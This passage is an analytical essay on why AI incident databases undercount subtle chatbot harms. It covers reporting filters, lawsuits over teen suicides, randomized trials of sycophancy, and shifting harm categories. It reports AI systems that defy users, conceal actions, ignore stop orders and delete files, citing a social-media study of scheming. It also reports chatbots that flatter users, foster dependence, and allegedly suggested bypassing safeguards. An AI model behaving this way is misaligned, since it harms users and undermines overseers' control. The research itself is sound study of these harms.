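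Whether companies disclose a risk depends heavily on who would bear the harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM with the filings in which companies registered with the US securities regulator must describe risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they could check filings from both before and after the event. The companies themselves reported only 33 of these, fewer than 2%. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Tesla warned investors about unsafe use of its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not mention comparable risks from their chatbots.

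That comparison starts from incidents that were already public, so it cannot show how many harms companies kept private. It also leaves out companies that do not file with the regulator, such as OpenAI. Companies seem no more forthcoming with the databases. The AIID began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

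Whether a harm enters the AIID depends on whether a contributor notices coverage of it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they come across in ordinary reading, though some run keyword searches or use translation tools to follow foreign coverage. Contributors are therefore more likely to see a story about a crash covered by forty outlets than a local paper's feature on a widower who no longer leaves the house.

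The last filter, scope, is the database's own definition of an incident. A crash easily meets this definition, but a case of dependence that passes the other five filters may still arrive as part of a survey or an article about a trend, which the AIID would file as an issue rather than an incident. A large number of complaints is not enough by itself. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage do not turn an inconvenience into an incident.

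A shocking chatbot reply can reach the public record almost as easily as a crash. The study of company filings includes a November 2024 incident in which Google's Gemini told a student to die. Anyone who receives such a reply can show the harm, identify the system and preserve the evidence with a single screenshot, which would not be possible for mild flattery spread over a year.

### How small differences multiply

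Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively", but they give no pass rate for any stage. The pass rates below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Growing dependence | Crash's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.99 | 0.2 | 5 times |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.8 times |
| Recording | 0.99 | 0.3 | 3.3 times |
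| Disclosure | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 times |
| Capture | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 times |
| Scope | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.8 times |
| All six | 0.72 | 0.000014 | about 50,000 times |

The crash has a 72% chance of entering the record, and the case of dependence has a chance of about 1.4 in 100,000. Disclosure accounts for much of the gap. But the crash is also three to five times likelier to pass each of the other five filters, which together would make it about 1,100 times likelier to enter the record even if both cases were equally likely to be disclosed.

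Suppose there were 100 fatal crashes and a million cases of serious dependence in one year. The database would gain about 72 crashes and 14 cases of dependence. Someone who treated it as a representative sample would conclude that fatal crashes were about five times as common as serious dependence, when dependence was in fact 10,000 times as common.

An analyst can multiply the rates even if the filters are not independent, as long as each rate applies only to cases that passed the earlier filters. The disclosure rate, for instance, must be the chance that someone speaks up about a dependence that people have already noticed, linked to an app and documented. Using the average rate for all cases at every filter would usually make the product too low, because whatever gets a case through one filter tends to help it through the next.

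A crisis has this effect. Suppose that one dependent user in 100 attempts suicide, and that these cases pass the six filters at rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Each of these cases then has a nearly 6% chance of entering the database. If the other 99 users keep the rates in the table, the overall chance for a case of dependence rises to about 60 in 100,000. The crash is then about 1,200 times as likely to be recorded as a case of dependence, down from 50,000 times. But about 98% of the recorded cases of dependence now come from the 1% of users who attempted suicide, so nearly all of them are untypical. The AIID's entries on sycophancy, which include an eviction, an embolism and a suicide attempt, look much like a sample drawn in this way.

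### Recorded cases against an estimate

Nobody knows what share of subtle harms reaches the public record, because there is no full count of the harms. Mengesha and colleagues come closest, for self-harm, by comparing their database searches with an estimate of the underlying conversations. They took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, combined it with the company's test results on how often its models responded badly, and scaled the result to all US chatbot users. They estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. The AIID held six individual cases for that year.

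The two numbers count different things. A poor reply may do no harm, one person may account for many conversations, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. These mismatches could explain most of the difference. Still, if only one conversation in 1,000 left someone worse off, there would have been 4,000 such cases, and the AIID would have recorded 0.15% of them. The share would presumably be lower for a harm that, unlike this one, never ends in a death.

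Surveys suggest that many people could be affected without anyone hearing of it. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and another from spring 2025 in which 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Neither figure measures harm, and many of these people may have benefited. But the figures show that such conversations are ordinary for tens of millions of people, most of whom will never appear in a news story, whether the chatbot helped them or not.

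### News coverage and the case of labor

Both main databases depend heavily on journalism, so they reflect what journalists choose to cover. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent marginalized groups, events inside private organizations, and harms that unfold "as ordinary administration". They advise editors to search local outlets and regulators' sites, and to use non-English search terms, where they can. Language barriers make subtle harms even less likely to be recorded. A companion app used mainly in Indonesian might affect its users in the same way as an English-language one, but an English-speaking contributor would probably never see the one article about it.

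Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how these preferences affect the record of harms to workers. Many of those harms, like subtle behavioral ones, build up slowly and spread over many people. On August 1, 2024, Ledford retrieved every US incident since the start of 2023 for which AIM listed workers as an affected group. There were 600, with 6,744 news reports attached. AIM marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of its entries overall. The incidents also clustered in arts and entertainment, in a period that included the Hollywood strikes over AI.

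The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford searched the text of its 3,545 reports, which covered 721 incidents, for seven terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The search matched 126 incidents, and after reading the reports, Ledford judged that 57 of these incidents, or 8% of all incidents in the database, concerned harm to workers from AI in the workplace. Some terms worked much better than others. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labor, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

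Ledford concluded that the two trackers could not support policy on protecting workers, but the evidence for selection is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Without an independent count of harm in each industry, the study cannot measure how overrepresented entertainment is. Some entries also exist but are hard to find, because a keyword search misses any incident whose articles use other words. The study does show well how much the record depends on a reporter's framing, as articles often mentioned labor only in the background of a story about something else. Coverage of dependence on AI has the same problem, since an article about a teenager's death may give one sentence to the months in which he stopped seeing his friends.

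### Going around the press

If journalists limit which harms get recorded, researchers could collect reports directly from users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X, formerly Twitter, for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that seemed to defy their users or conceal what they were doing. They collected 3.39 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A language model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger model found clear evidence of such behavior in 895. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents. The AIID had captured only a small fraction of them.

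Part of that shortfall comes from the AIID's scope rather than from press coverage. Under the AIID's rules, it is not an incident when an AI agent ignores an order to stop but does no damage, and most of the harms Shaffer Shane and colleagues found were minor or easy to reverse. But they also found deleted databases and lost files, which would plausibly qualify, so the study is good evidence that news-based records miss real events when these are technical and nobody dies.

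Monthly incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 over the period, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not easily explain the rise in incidents. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of AI agents or a change in what people choose to post could explain it.

X has its own selection bias. Its users include many technology professionals, so posts there cover coding tools more than consumer chatbots. Confidentiality may prevent employees from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not notice anything odd. The researchers also looked for cases in which a model's written reasoning misrepresented how it had reached its answer. They found no clear ones and suggested that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. This result matters most for manipulation and sycophancy.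 A programmer whose files have vanished knows that something went wrong and has a screenshot to prove it, but someone whom a chatbot has flattered for weeks does not know and has nothing obvious to post. Searching social media therefore removes the reliance on journalists to report incidents, but still depends on users to notice them.

Consumer complaints are another record that the press does not filter. Anyone in the United States can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, without a reporter's interest or a lawyer's help. The complaint can describe a harm that involved no death, lawsuit or famous person. Complaints are also more private than posts on X, which should make it easier to report embarrassing harms.

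A person who complains to the FTC must have noticed the harm, blamed the chatbot and thought of the FTC as the place to report it. Reporting an unwanted charge to a consumer agency feels much more natural than reporting that you have become too attached to a chatbot. Someone with a delusion might complain about the wrong thing, for instance that the company is holding a conscious being captive. The complaints are also unverified, as are the reports that patients send to Britain's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite as a precedent for learning from reports of uncertain reliability. Many complaints about dependence, with few matching news stories, would be good evidence that the press overlooks the problem. But a low number of complaints would show very little, since contented users seldom complain.

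### When publicity pushes the other way

Publicity can make subtle harms more likely to enter the record by raising several pass rates at once. After a harm becomes news, more people recognize it in their own lives, relatives start asking about chatbots, lawyers look for clients and editors know what to search for. In the invented example, suppose that a year of headlines raises detection from 0.2 to 0.3, attribution from 0.2 to 0.4, disclosure from 0.02 to 0.06 and capture from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance that a case of dependence enters the record rises 18-fold, to about 26 in 100,000, so entries increase about 18-fold even if the number of dependent people stays the same. An analyst comparing the two years could not assume that the bias had stayed the same.

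Litigation over ChatGPT may be working in this way. In September 2026, Calvert wrote in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) that the Florida attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI probably offered other plaintiffs a "playbook". The following month, eight states sued the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The order of events does not prove that one suit led to the others. The states might have been responding separately to the same harms, and Meta's recent agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety could also have encouraged them. Whatever the cause, each new case brings another round of articles, which AIM can turn into a new entry.

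Recorded harms also receive very uneven attention. Richards and colleagues analyzed 962 AIID incidents with a total of 4,743 reports, and found that each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of about five. This affects how prominent an incident looks in the AIID, but not the number of incidents.

A heavily publicized harm can be undercounted and still be over-represented relative to other harms. In the example, the database still misses more than 99.9% of cases of dependence after the headlines, but dependence now looks 18 times as common as before relative to any other quiet harm that had the same pass rates and no headlines. Something similar may be happening among real subtle harms. Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots have lawsuits, grieving families and a name that headline writers can use. Misplaced confidence in a business plan that a chatbot overpraised has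 none of these, so it could look very rare in the records. Publicity can also lead people to blame a chatbot for a decline that it did not cause, which adds false cases along with true ones.

### Whether better search would remove the bias

These databases are young and underfunded. With more contributors, automated searches in every major language, and access to court records and social media, they would find some of the incidents they now miss, perhaps most of them. The language gap is largely a matter of effort, since Atherton added a cluster of Kosovo entries by deliberately searching for them. In the study of X, a small team found hundreds of incidents in five months. Better search would also increase the count of quiet harms proportionally more than that of loud ones, because contributors already find nearly every fatal crash.

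But search affects almost nothing except capture. In the invented example, perfect capture would raise the chance that a case of dependence enters the database from 1.4 to 4.8 in 100,000. The crash would then be about 17,000 times as likely to enter as the case of dependence, down from about 50,000 times. If the database also dropped its scope rule and accepted every case it found, the chance for dependence would reach 24 in 100,000. It could go no higher, because the other cases would have failed at detection, attribution, recording or disclosure, leaving contributors no public document to submit.

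Psychiatrists and school counselors who contributed to incident records could help detect harms and attribute them to AI, which no search tool can do. A psychiatrist who asks every new patient about chatbot use might detect dependence that the patient had never mentioned, and a school counselor might connect a pupil's withdrawal with an app. But they learn these things in confidence, and they mostly meet people who are already unwell enough to need help. A user who is only a little lonelier and a little surer of himself than he was a year ago has no reason to see either of them.

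## Attribution: whether the AI system caused the harm

A case can pass all six filters and enter a database even if nobody knows what caused the harm. The phrase "AI-related harm" makes this easy to overlook because it combines four questions:

1. Involvement: did an AI system take part in what happened?
2. Influence: did its output change what a person believed, felt or did?
3. Harm: did that change produce the injury?
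4. Responsibility: who, if anyone, should answer for it?

Suppose a man resigns after a chatbot has encouraged him to for months, and he falls into debt. His chat history shows that the chatbot was involved. It is less certain that the chatbot influenced him, because he may have already decided to leave and used it only for reassurance. Even if the chatbot changed his mind, he might have fallen into debt anyway, for example if his employer had closed a month later. Responsibility also depends on other facts, such as what the developer could have foreseen.

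Lawsuits are often decided on only one of these questions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's response to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Both arguments concern responsibility, and a court could accept them even if ChatGPT had influenced the gunman.

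A single chat history can also raise separate questions about different harms. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a state case centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and a federal case on whether it contributed to the suicide. A judge refused to pause the federal case in April 2026, partly because he doubted that the state case would resolve all the federal issues. The courts could find that ChatGPT contributed to one death but not the other without contradicting each other.

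Influence is usually the hardest of the four to establish from documents. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind" suffers around people. After his death, his father found the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek term behind it, 32 times in three of his ChatGPT sessions. The father believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The unusual word is useful evidence because it links the conversations to what Mathias wrote on the painting. But a word count doesn't show who introduced the idea, or whether it deepened his distress or gave him a way to describe it.

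### When AI involvement is itself in doubt

It can even be uncertain whether an AI system was involved. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defense brief cited two cases that did not exist. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted to not checking enough and could not explain the citations, but said that no generative AI "was used to write" that section of the brief. The court struck the citations and the related arguments and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI.

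A tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence still listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but gave generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America points out that the tracker's published method excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The method also requires an exact quotation from the source, but a genuine quotation may not support the category assigned to the case.

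The listing may still be correct. Language models are known for inventing plausible citations, and the denial covers only the writing of the passage. The lawyer could have copied the citations from an AI-generated search result or someone else's draft. An accurate entry would therefore list AI as a suspected source.

An earlier Nebraska case gave better grounds for suspecting AI use. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the state's Supreme Court, the opposing party asserted that AI had produced the many false citations and quotations in a brief. The lawyer who filed the brief denied using AI and blamed careless copying and a cracked laptop screen, according to Legal AI Governance's tracker entry, *Prososki v. Regan*. The entry still lists AI as the tool. The court found that the lawyer's explanations "lack credibility", according to Mealey's *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer*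 (2026). That finding makes AI use more likely but doesn't prove it.

When someone has talked with a chatbot, the AI system's involvement is usually clear, but its effect on the user leaves no evidence comparable to a fictitious citation. If a tracker can overstate AI's role in a false citation, it can more easily overstate AI's role in a change in a person's mood or beliefs.

### The but-for test and its limits

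The AIID's causal question, whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, is what lawyers call a but-for test. It works well when a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Only seconds separate the car's action from the injury, few other things could have caused it, and investigators can reconstruct what would have happened if the car had stopped.

The test is much harder to apply to a student who drops out of university after six months of talking to a chatbot about whether her degree is worthwhile. If she had been depressed for two years before those conversations began, an editor would have to estimate whether she would have left anyway, which is hard because many depressed students leave and many stay.

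Suppose she also read on an online forum that the degree was pointless, and either the forum or the chatbot would have been enough to persuade her to leave. She would still have left if one of them had been missing, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though together they persuaded her. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

A long conversation also makes attribution harder. If the chatbot sent her 2,000 replies, removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing, while removing all of them might have kept her at university. The editor must also decide what to compare the conversations with. With no chatbot at all, she might have talked to nobody and left sooner. With a chatbot that urged her to see a tutor, she might have stayed. Whether the conversations look harmful therefore depends on which comparison the editor chooses.

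Atherton and McGregor make some allowance for these problems. They call the test practical and "usually sufficient", and tell editors that an AI system can be implicated without being the sole or dominant cause. Their wording covers a system's outputs and omissions, so an editor can compare what a chatbot did with what it should have done. They also warn that implicating a system does not prove a technical defect or unlawful conduct. But an entry does not give the probability that the harm would not have happened without the system, so a robotaxi collision and a disputed case of influence can look alike in a count.

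Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty about causes unavoidable in incident reporting. One of the AIID's classification schemes lets annotators separate known causes of a technical failure from likely ones, and it covered 188 incidents at the time of their paper. Extending this distinction to human consequences would help, but it would not supply the missing evidence. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they use as an example, a discriminatory algorithm helped to falsely accuse families of fraud, and many children went into foster care. Even though this was an official process, it is unclear when the faulty components entered it or when the harm to the families could be said to have ended.

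### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits over suicides sometimes make long extracts from conversations public, which most incident reports cannot do. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* summarizes her claim that a chatbot drew him into sexualized conversations and prompted him to kill himself.

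The published extracts show that he used the service and suggest that he was strongly attached to one character. It is less clear from them whether the chats contributed to his death. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that when he mentioned suicidal thoughts, the character told him not to talk that way. In their last exchange, he said he could come home to the character right away, and the reply urged him to do so. Garcia's lawyers inferred that this reply encouraged his death. It would also fit an ordinary romantic role-play, but its influence depended on how he understood it in his distress, and he can no longer be asked.

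The complaint says that Setzer became withdrawn after he started using the app in 2023. That timing supports his mother's account, although mental health problems often first appear at about that age. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health. He might have talked to the chatbot more because he felt worse, felt worse because he talked to it, or both.

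Character.AI mainly argued that it was not responsible because the constitutional protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. It also said that the boy had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit, which the service allowed. If so, some of the words logged as the chatbot's were his own. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish what caused the boy's death.

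The case never reached a jury. A January 7, 2026 court filing announced a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle other families' suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

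A settlement is weak evidence about causation because settling can make financial sense whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a company thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, would owe $50 million if it lost, and would spend $5 million on a trial. Going to trial would cost it $15 million on average, so settling for $12 million would be sensible even though it expects to win. Settling would also avoid publicity and the disclosure of internal documents. A family with strong evidence may settle to avoid reliving a death in court. An incident editor therefore cannot infer from an undisclosed payment how likely the chatbot is to have caused the harm.

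### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. The family's representatives allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death (Tech Justice Law Project, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning*, 2025). The parents' law firm also alleges that the model fostered psychological dependence and discouraged him from confiding in his family (Edelson, 2026). The case includes alleged subtle harms that came before the death, but a database entry for the death could easily underplay them.

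Each side uses the transcripts to support a different account. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. Both figures could be accurate, because a count of mentions includes replies that urged him to get help. The number of referrals doesn't show what ChatGPT said in between. To judge ChatGPT's influence on him, a reader would need to see the exchanges in order, including how he responded to each kind of reply.

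OpenAI also argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had told it he had reached out to people around him without success, and that he had increased his dose of a medication known to carry a risk of suicidal thoughts in young people. If true, these facts make it more plausible that he would have died even without the chatbot. They don't rule out its influence, since a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk. The AIID's test depends on what would probably have happened to Adam without the chatbot, and his long history of distress would make that harder to estimate.

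OpenAI said that Adam broke its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, while the complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around them. A user's misuse may reduce the company's responsibility, but it does not change how a reply affected that user.

An amended complaint from October 2025 added the allegation that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The parents connect these increases to OpenAI's decision to relax its safeguards. The increases are consistent with that claim, but a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have talked to ChatGPT more, and more often about self-harm. Comparing him with similar users before and after the change would help separate the two explanations.

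The public may see more of the conversations. OpenAI (2025) submitted its transcripts under seal, and wrote in a December update that the family had chosen to keep only selected portions sealed. Full transcripts would correct misleading extracts from either side, but they would omit what happened at home and at school, and what the boy was thinking but didn't type.

A trial could be far off. In February, the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases, including the Raine case over the parents' opposition (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July, lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. In December,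 KQED described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

A verdict would be better evidence than a settlement, because both sides would have tested each other's evidence in public. But California jurors normally decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and in civil cases they need only find this more likely than not. A jury could reasonably find against OpenAI while thinking there was a 40% chance that its finding was wrong.

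### Confounding and reverse causation

Single cases are hard to settle, and a simple comparison of many users can mislead because people choose whether to use a chatbot and how much. Lonely people may seek one out, so loneliness can cause heavy use. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause.

Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than other people even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people use the chatbot heavily, compared with one in eight of the other 800. That makes 200 heavy users, of whom 100 (50%) are lonely. Of the 800 people who are not heavy users, 100 (12.5%) are lonely. Heavy users are therefore four times as likely to be lonely.

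Confounding is a related problem, in which something else affects both chatbot use and the outcome. A divorce, for example, can make someone lonely and also give them more free time to spend with a chatbot. Researchers can adjust only for causes they have measured. Confounding can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. If sociable people were the first to adopt chatbots, users might look less lonely than non-users even while the chatbots were making them lonelier.

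Following people over time helps to establish which change came first, but it does not fully settle whether the chatbot caused the harm, because someone may turn to a chatbot at the first sign of a decline that was going to continue anyway. Loneliness can also lead to heavier use, which then deepens the loneliness. Random assignment ensures that people's circumstances do not determine which chatbot they receive. With enough participants, the groups should be similar in both known and unknown ways, so a later difference between them probably comes from the assignment.

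### What randomized trials have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

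Participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the trial's best-known result, the correlation between heavy use and loneliness, does not come from the random assignment. The randomized comparisons gave smaller and more mixed results. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Voice at first seemed to protect people better than text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

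The trial also had no group that stayed off chatbots, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but cannot show whether using it at all made people lonelier. Participants used it for a few minutes a day for a month, far less than the months of intense conversation described in the lawsuits.

Trials of sycophancy have found clearer effects, though mostly on what people think and intend. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read a hypothetical conflict and either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had instructed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

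After the live conversations, people in the sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The hypothetical conflicts produced larger differences, of about 62% and 28%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. These results are good evidence that the model influenced people, because random assignment rules out the explanation that stubborn people prefer flattering chatbots. They are weaker evidence of harm, because the researchers measured intentions shortly after the conversation, and some participants may have been in the right or may have apologized the next day.

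*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found a similar effect on political opinions. In three experiments with 3,285 people, conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain. The chatbots' one-sided selection of facts seemed to drive this effect, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If that is right, removing the validation would make a chatbot less pleasant without stopping the effect on attitudes.

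*Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) has the most informative design for studying emotional dependence. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to behave like a friend who wants closeness, and randomly assigned people to different strengths of this behavior. The trials included 3,532 people, some of whom took part for four weeks. People found the more relationship-seeking models appealing at first, but over time they enjoyed them less while showing more signs of attachment, including a growing wish to return to them.

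That pattern resembles the early stages of dependence, and the researchers controlled the behavior that produced it. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after a month. They did not show that participants lost friends or became unable to stop, so the results do not establish full emotional dependence.

Other trials point to benefits or to no lasting effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to a companion app reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Users could still be more isolated a year later, but the finding counts against any claim that chatbots simply make people lonely. *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in Britain, in which three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with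 GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. It therefore seems common for chatbots to influence what people do, even where researchers find no lasting change in how they feel.

Trials are poorly suited to rare and severe harms. If a chatbot doubled the yearly risk of a mental health crisis from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The OpenAI and MIT trial had about 109 people in each condition. Researchers also cannot ethically assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot they expect to make matters worse, so the people of most concern are usually missing from the evidence.

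### From averages to individuals, and back

A trial that measures an average effect can help estimate how likely it is that an AI system harmed a particular person, although a company's lawyers can correctly object that it doesn't prove it. In the earlier example of risky investments, flattery raised the number of bad decisions from 20,000 to 30,000. Assuming that flattery deterred nobody from a bad decision, there was a one in three chance that it made the difference for any given investor who made one.

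If flattery also deterred some people from investing, the chance that it caused a given bad investment is higher. Suppose that among a million users it deterred 5,000 who would otherwise have invested and persuaded 15,000 who would not have. The total still rises from 20,000 to 30,000, but flattery now accounts for half of the bad investments. A trial would show the same averages whether or not flattery deterred anyone, so it can establish only that the probability is at least one in three for an investor about whom nothing else is known.

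Some American courts reason similarly about toxic substances. They look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of an illness before accepting that it more likely than not caused a person's case. Details about the person can then change the estimate. A transcript showing that an investor was about to withdraw until the chatbot reassured him would raise it, and proof that he had already signed the contract would lower it. The trial makes it plausible that the chatbot influenced him, and the transcript helps show whether it did.

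A chatbot can cause harm even if its average effect is zero. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 people would have a crisis without the chatbot, and that using it prevents 30 of these crises but causes crises in 30 other people. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would show 100 crises in both, even though the chatbot caused 30 of those among its users. Researchers might detect this harm if they had measured a trait that the harmed people shared, such as a history of delusions.

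The same example shows why individual cases, however well documented, cannot establish the average effect. Relatives, lawyers and journalists could trace some of the 30 crises the chatbot caused, and each of those could become an incident record. The 30 people whose crises it prevented would have no harmful event to report, and many would not know they had avoided one.

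## Classification: how harm categories are applied and how they change

Once an incident is in a database, a person or a language model decides which kinds of harm it involved, and researchers count the incidents of each kind. A rising count of psychological harm may mean that chatbots are hurting more people, but it can also result from taxonomy drift, a change in the categories or in how coders apply them. For example, a database's editors may add a category or revise entries from earlier years, or its coders may start to read an old category more broadly.

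### How psychological harm left the categories and came back

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, 18 of these involved psychological harm. Only harm to social or political systems was more common, with 19.

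The second edition of CSET's taxonomy dropped psychological harm as a category. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separated tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. The new edition recorded three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledged that psychological harm was also relevant, but they gave priority to harms that were fairly frequent in the database, of interest to policymakers and comparatively easy to assess.

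That choice probably made the data more consistent, but it removed the category that best fits emotional dependence. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm could still appear in the data, because the field definitions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page count promoting self-harm as detrimental content. But that label describes only what the chatbot wrote, not what happened to the person who read it. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so its labels don't cover the later wave of lawsuits over chatbots.

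The MIT AI Incident Tracker based its harm scale on CSET's work. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) listed the scale's ten categories, which ran from physical harm to privacy infringement and did not include psychological harm. The scale still had ten categories at the end of June 2026. By November, MIT had added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, bringing the total to thirteen.

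The additions are an improvement, since the older scale had no good place for the effects of manipulation or dependence. But psychological harm was in the 2021 scheme, absent from the 2023 one and restored in the 2026 one. A chart that joined the three would show it disappearing and then returning, regardless of how much psychological harm chatbots caused over that period.

### How a new label can triple a count

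Suppose a database records 100 chatbot incidents a year for two years, and 30 each year involve psychological harm. The editors introduce a "psychological harm" label at the start of September in the first year. If incidents arrive evenly, the editors give the label to 10 of that year's 30 cases and file the other 20 under older headings, such as toxic content. In the second year they label all 30. The share of incidents labeled as psychological harm rises from 10% to 30%, even though the number of incidents involving it stays the same.

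If each incident can have only one label, an analyst might suspect that cases have moved between categories, because the total stays at 100 while the other categories together shrink from 90 to 70. MIT's scale allows one incident to have several types of harm, so the analyst wouldn't have this clue. The count for toxic content could stay level while psychological harm tripled, and the rise would look like an additional problem.

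### When the definition stays the same

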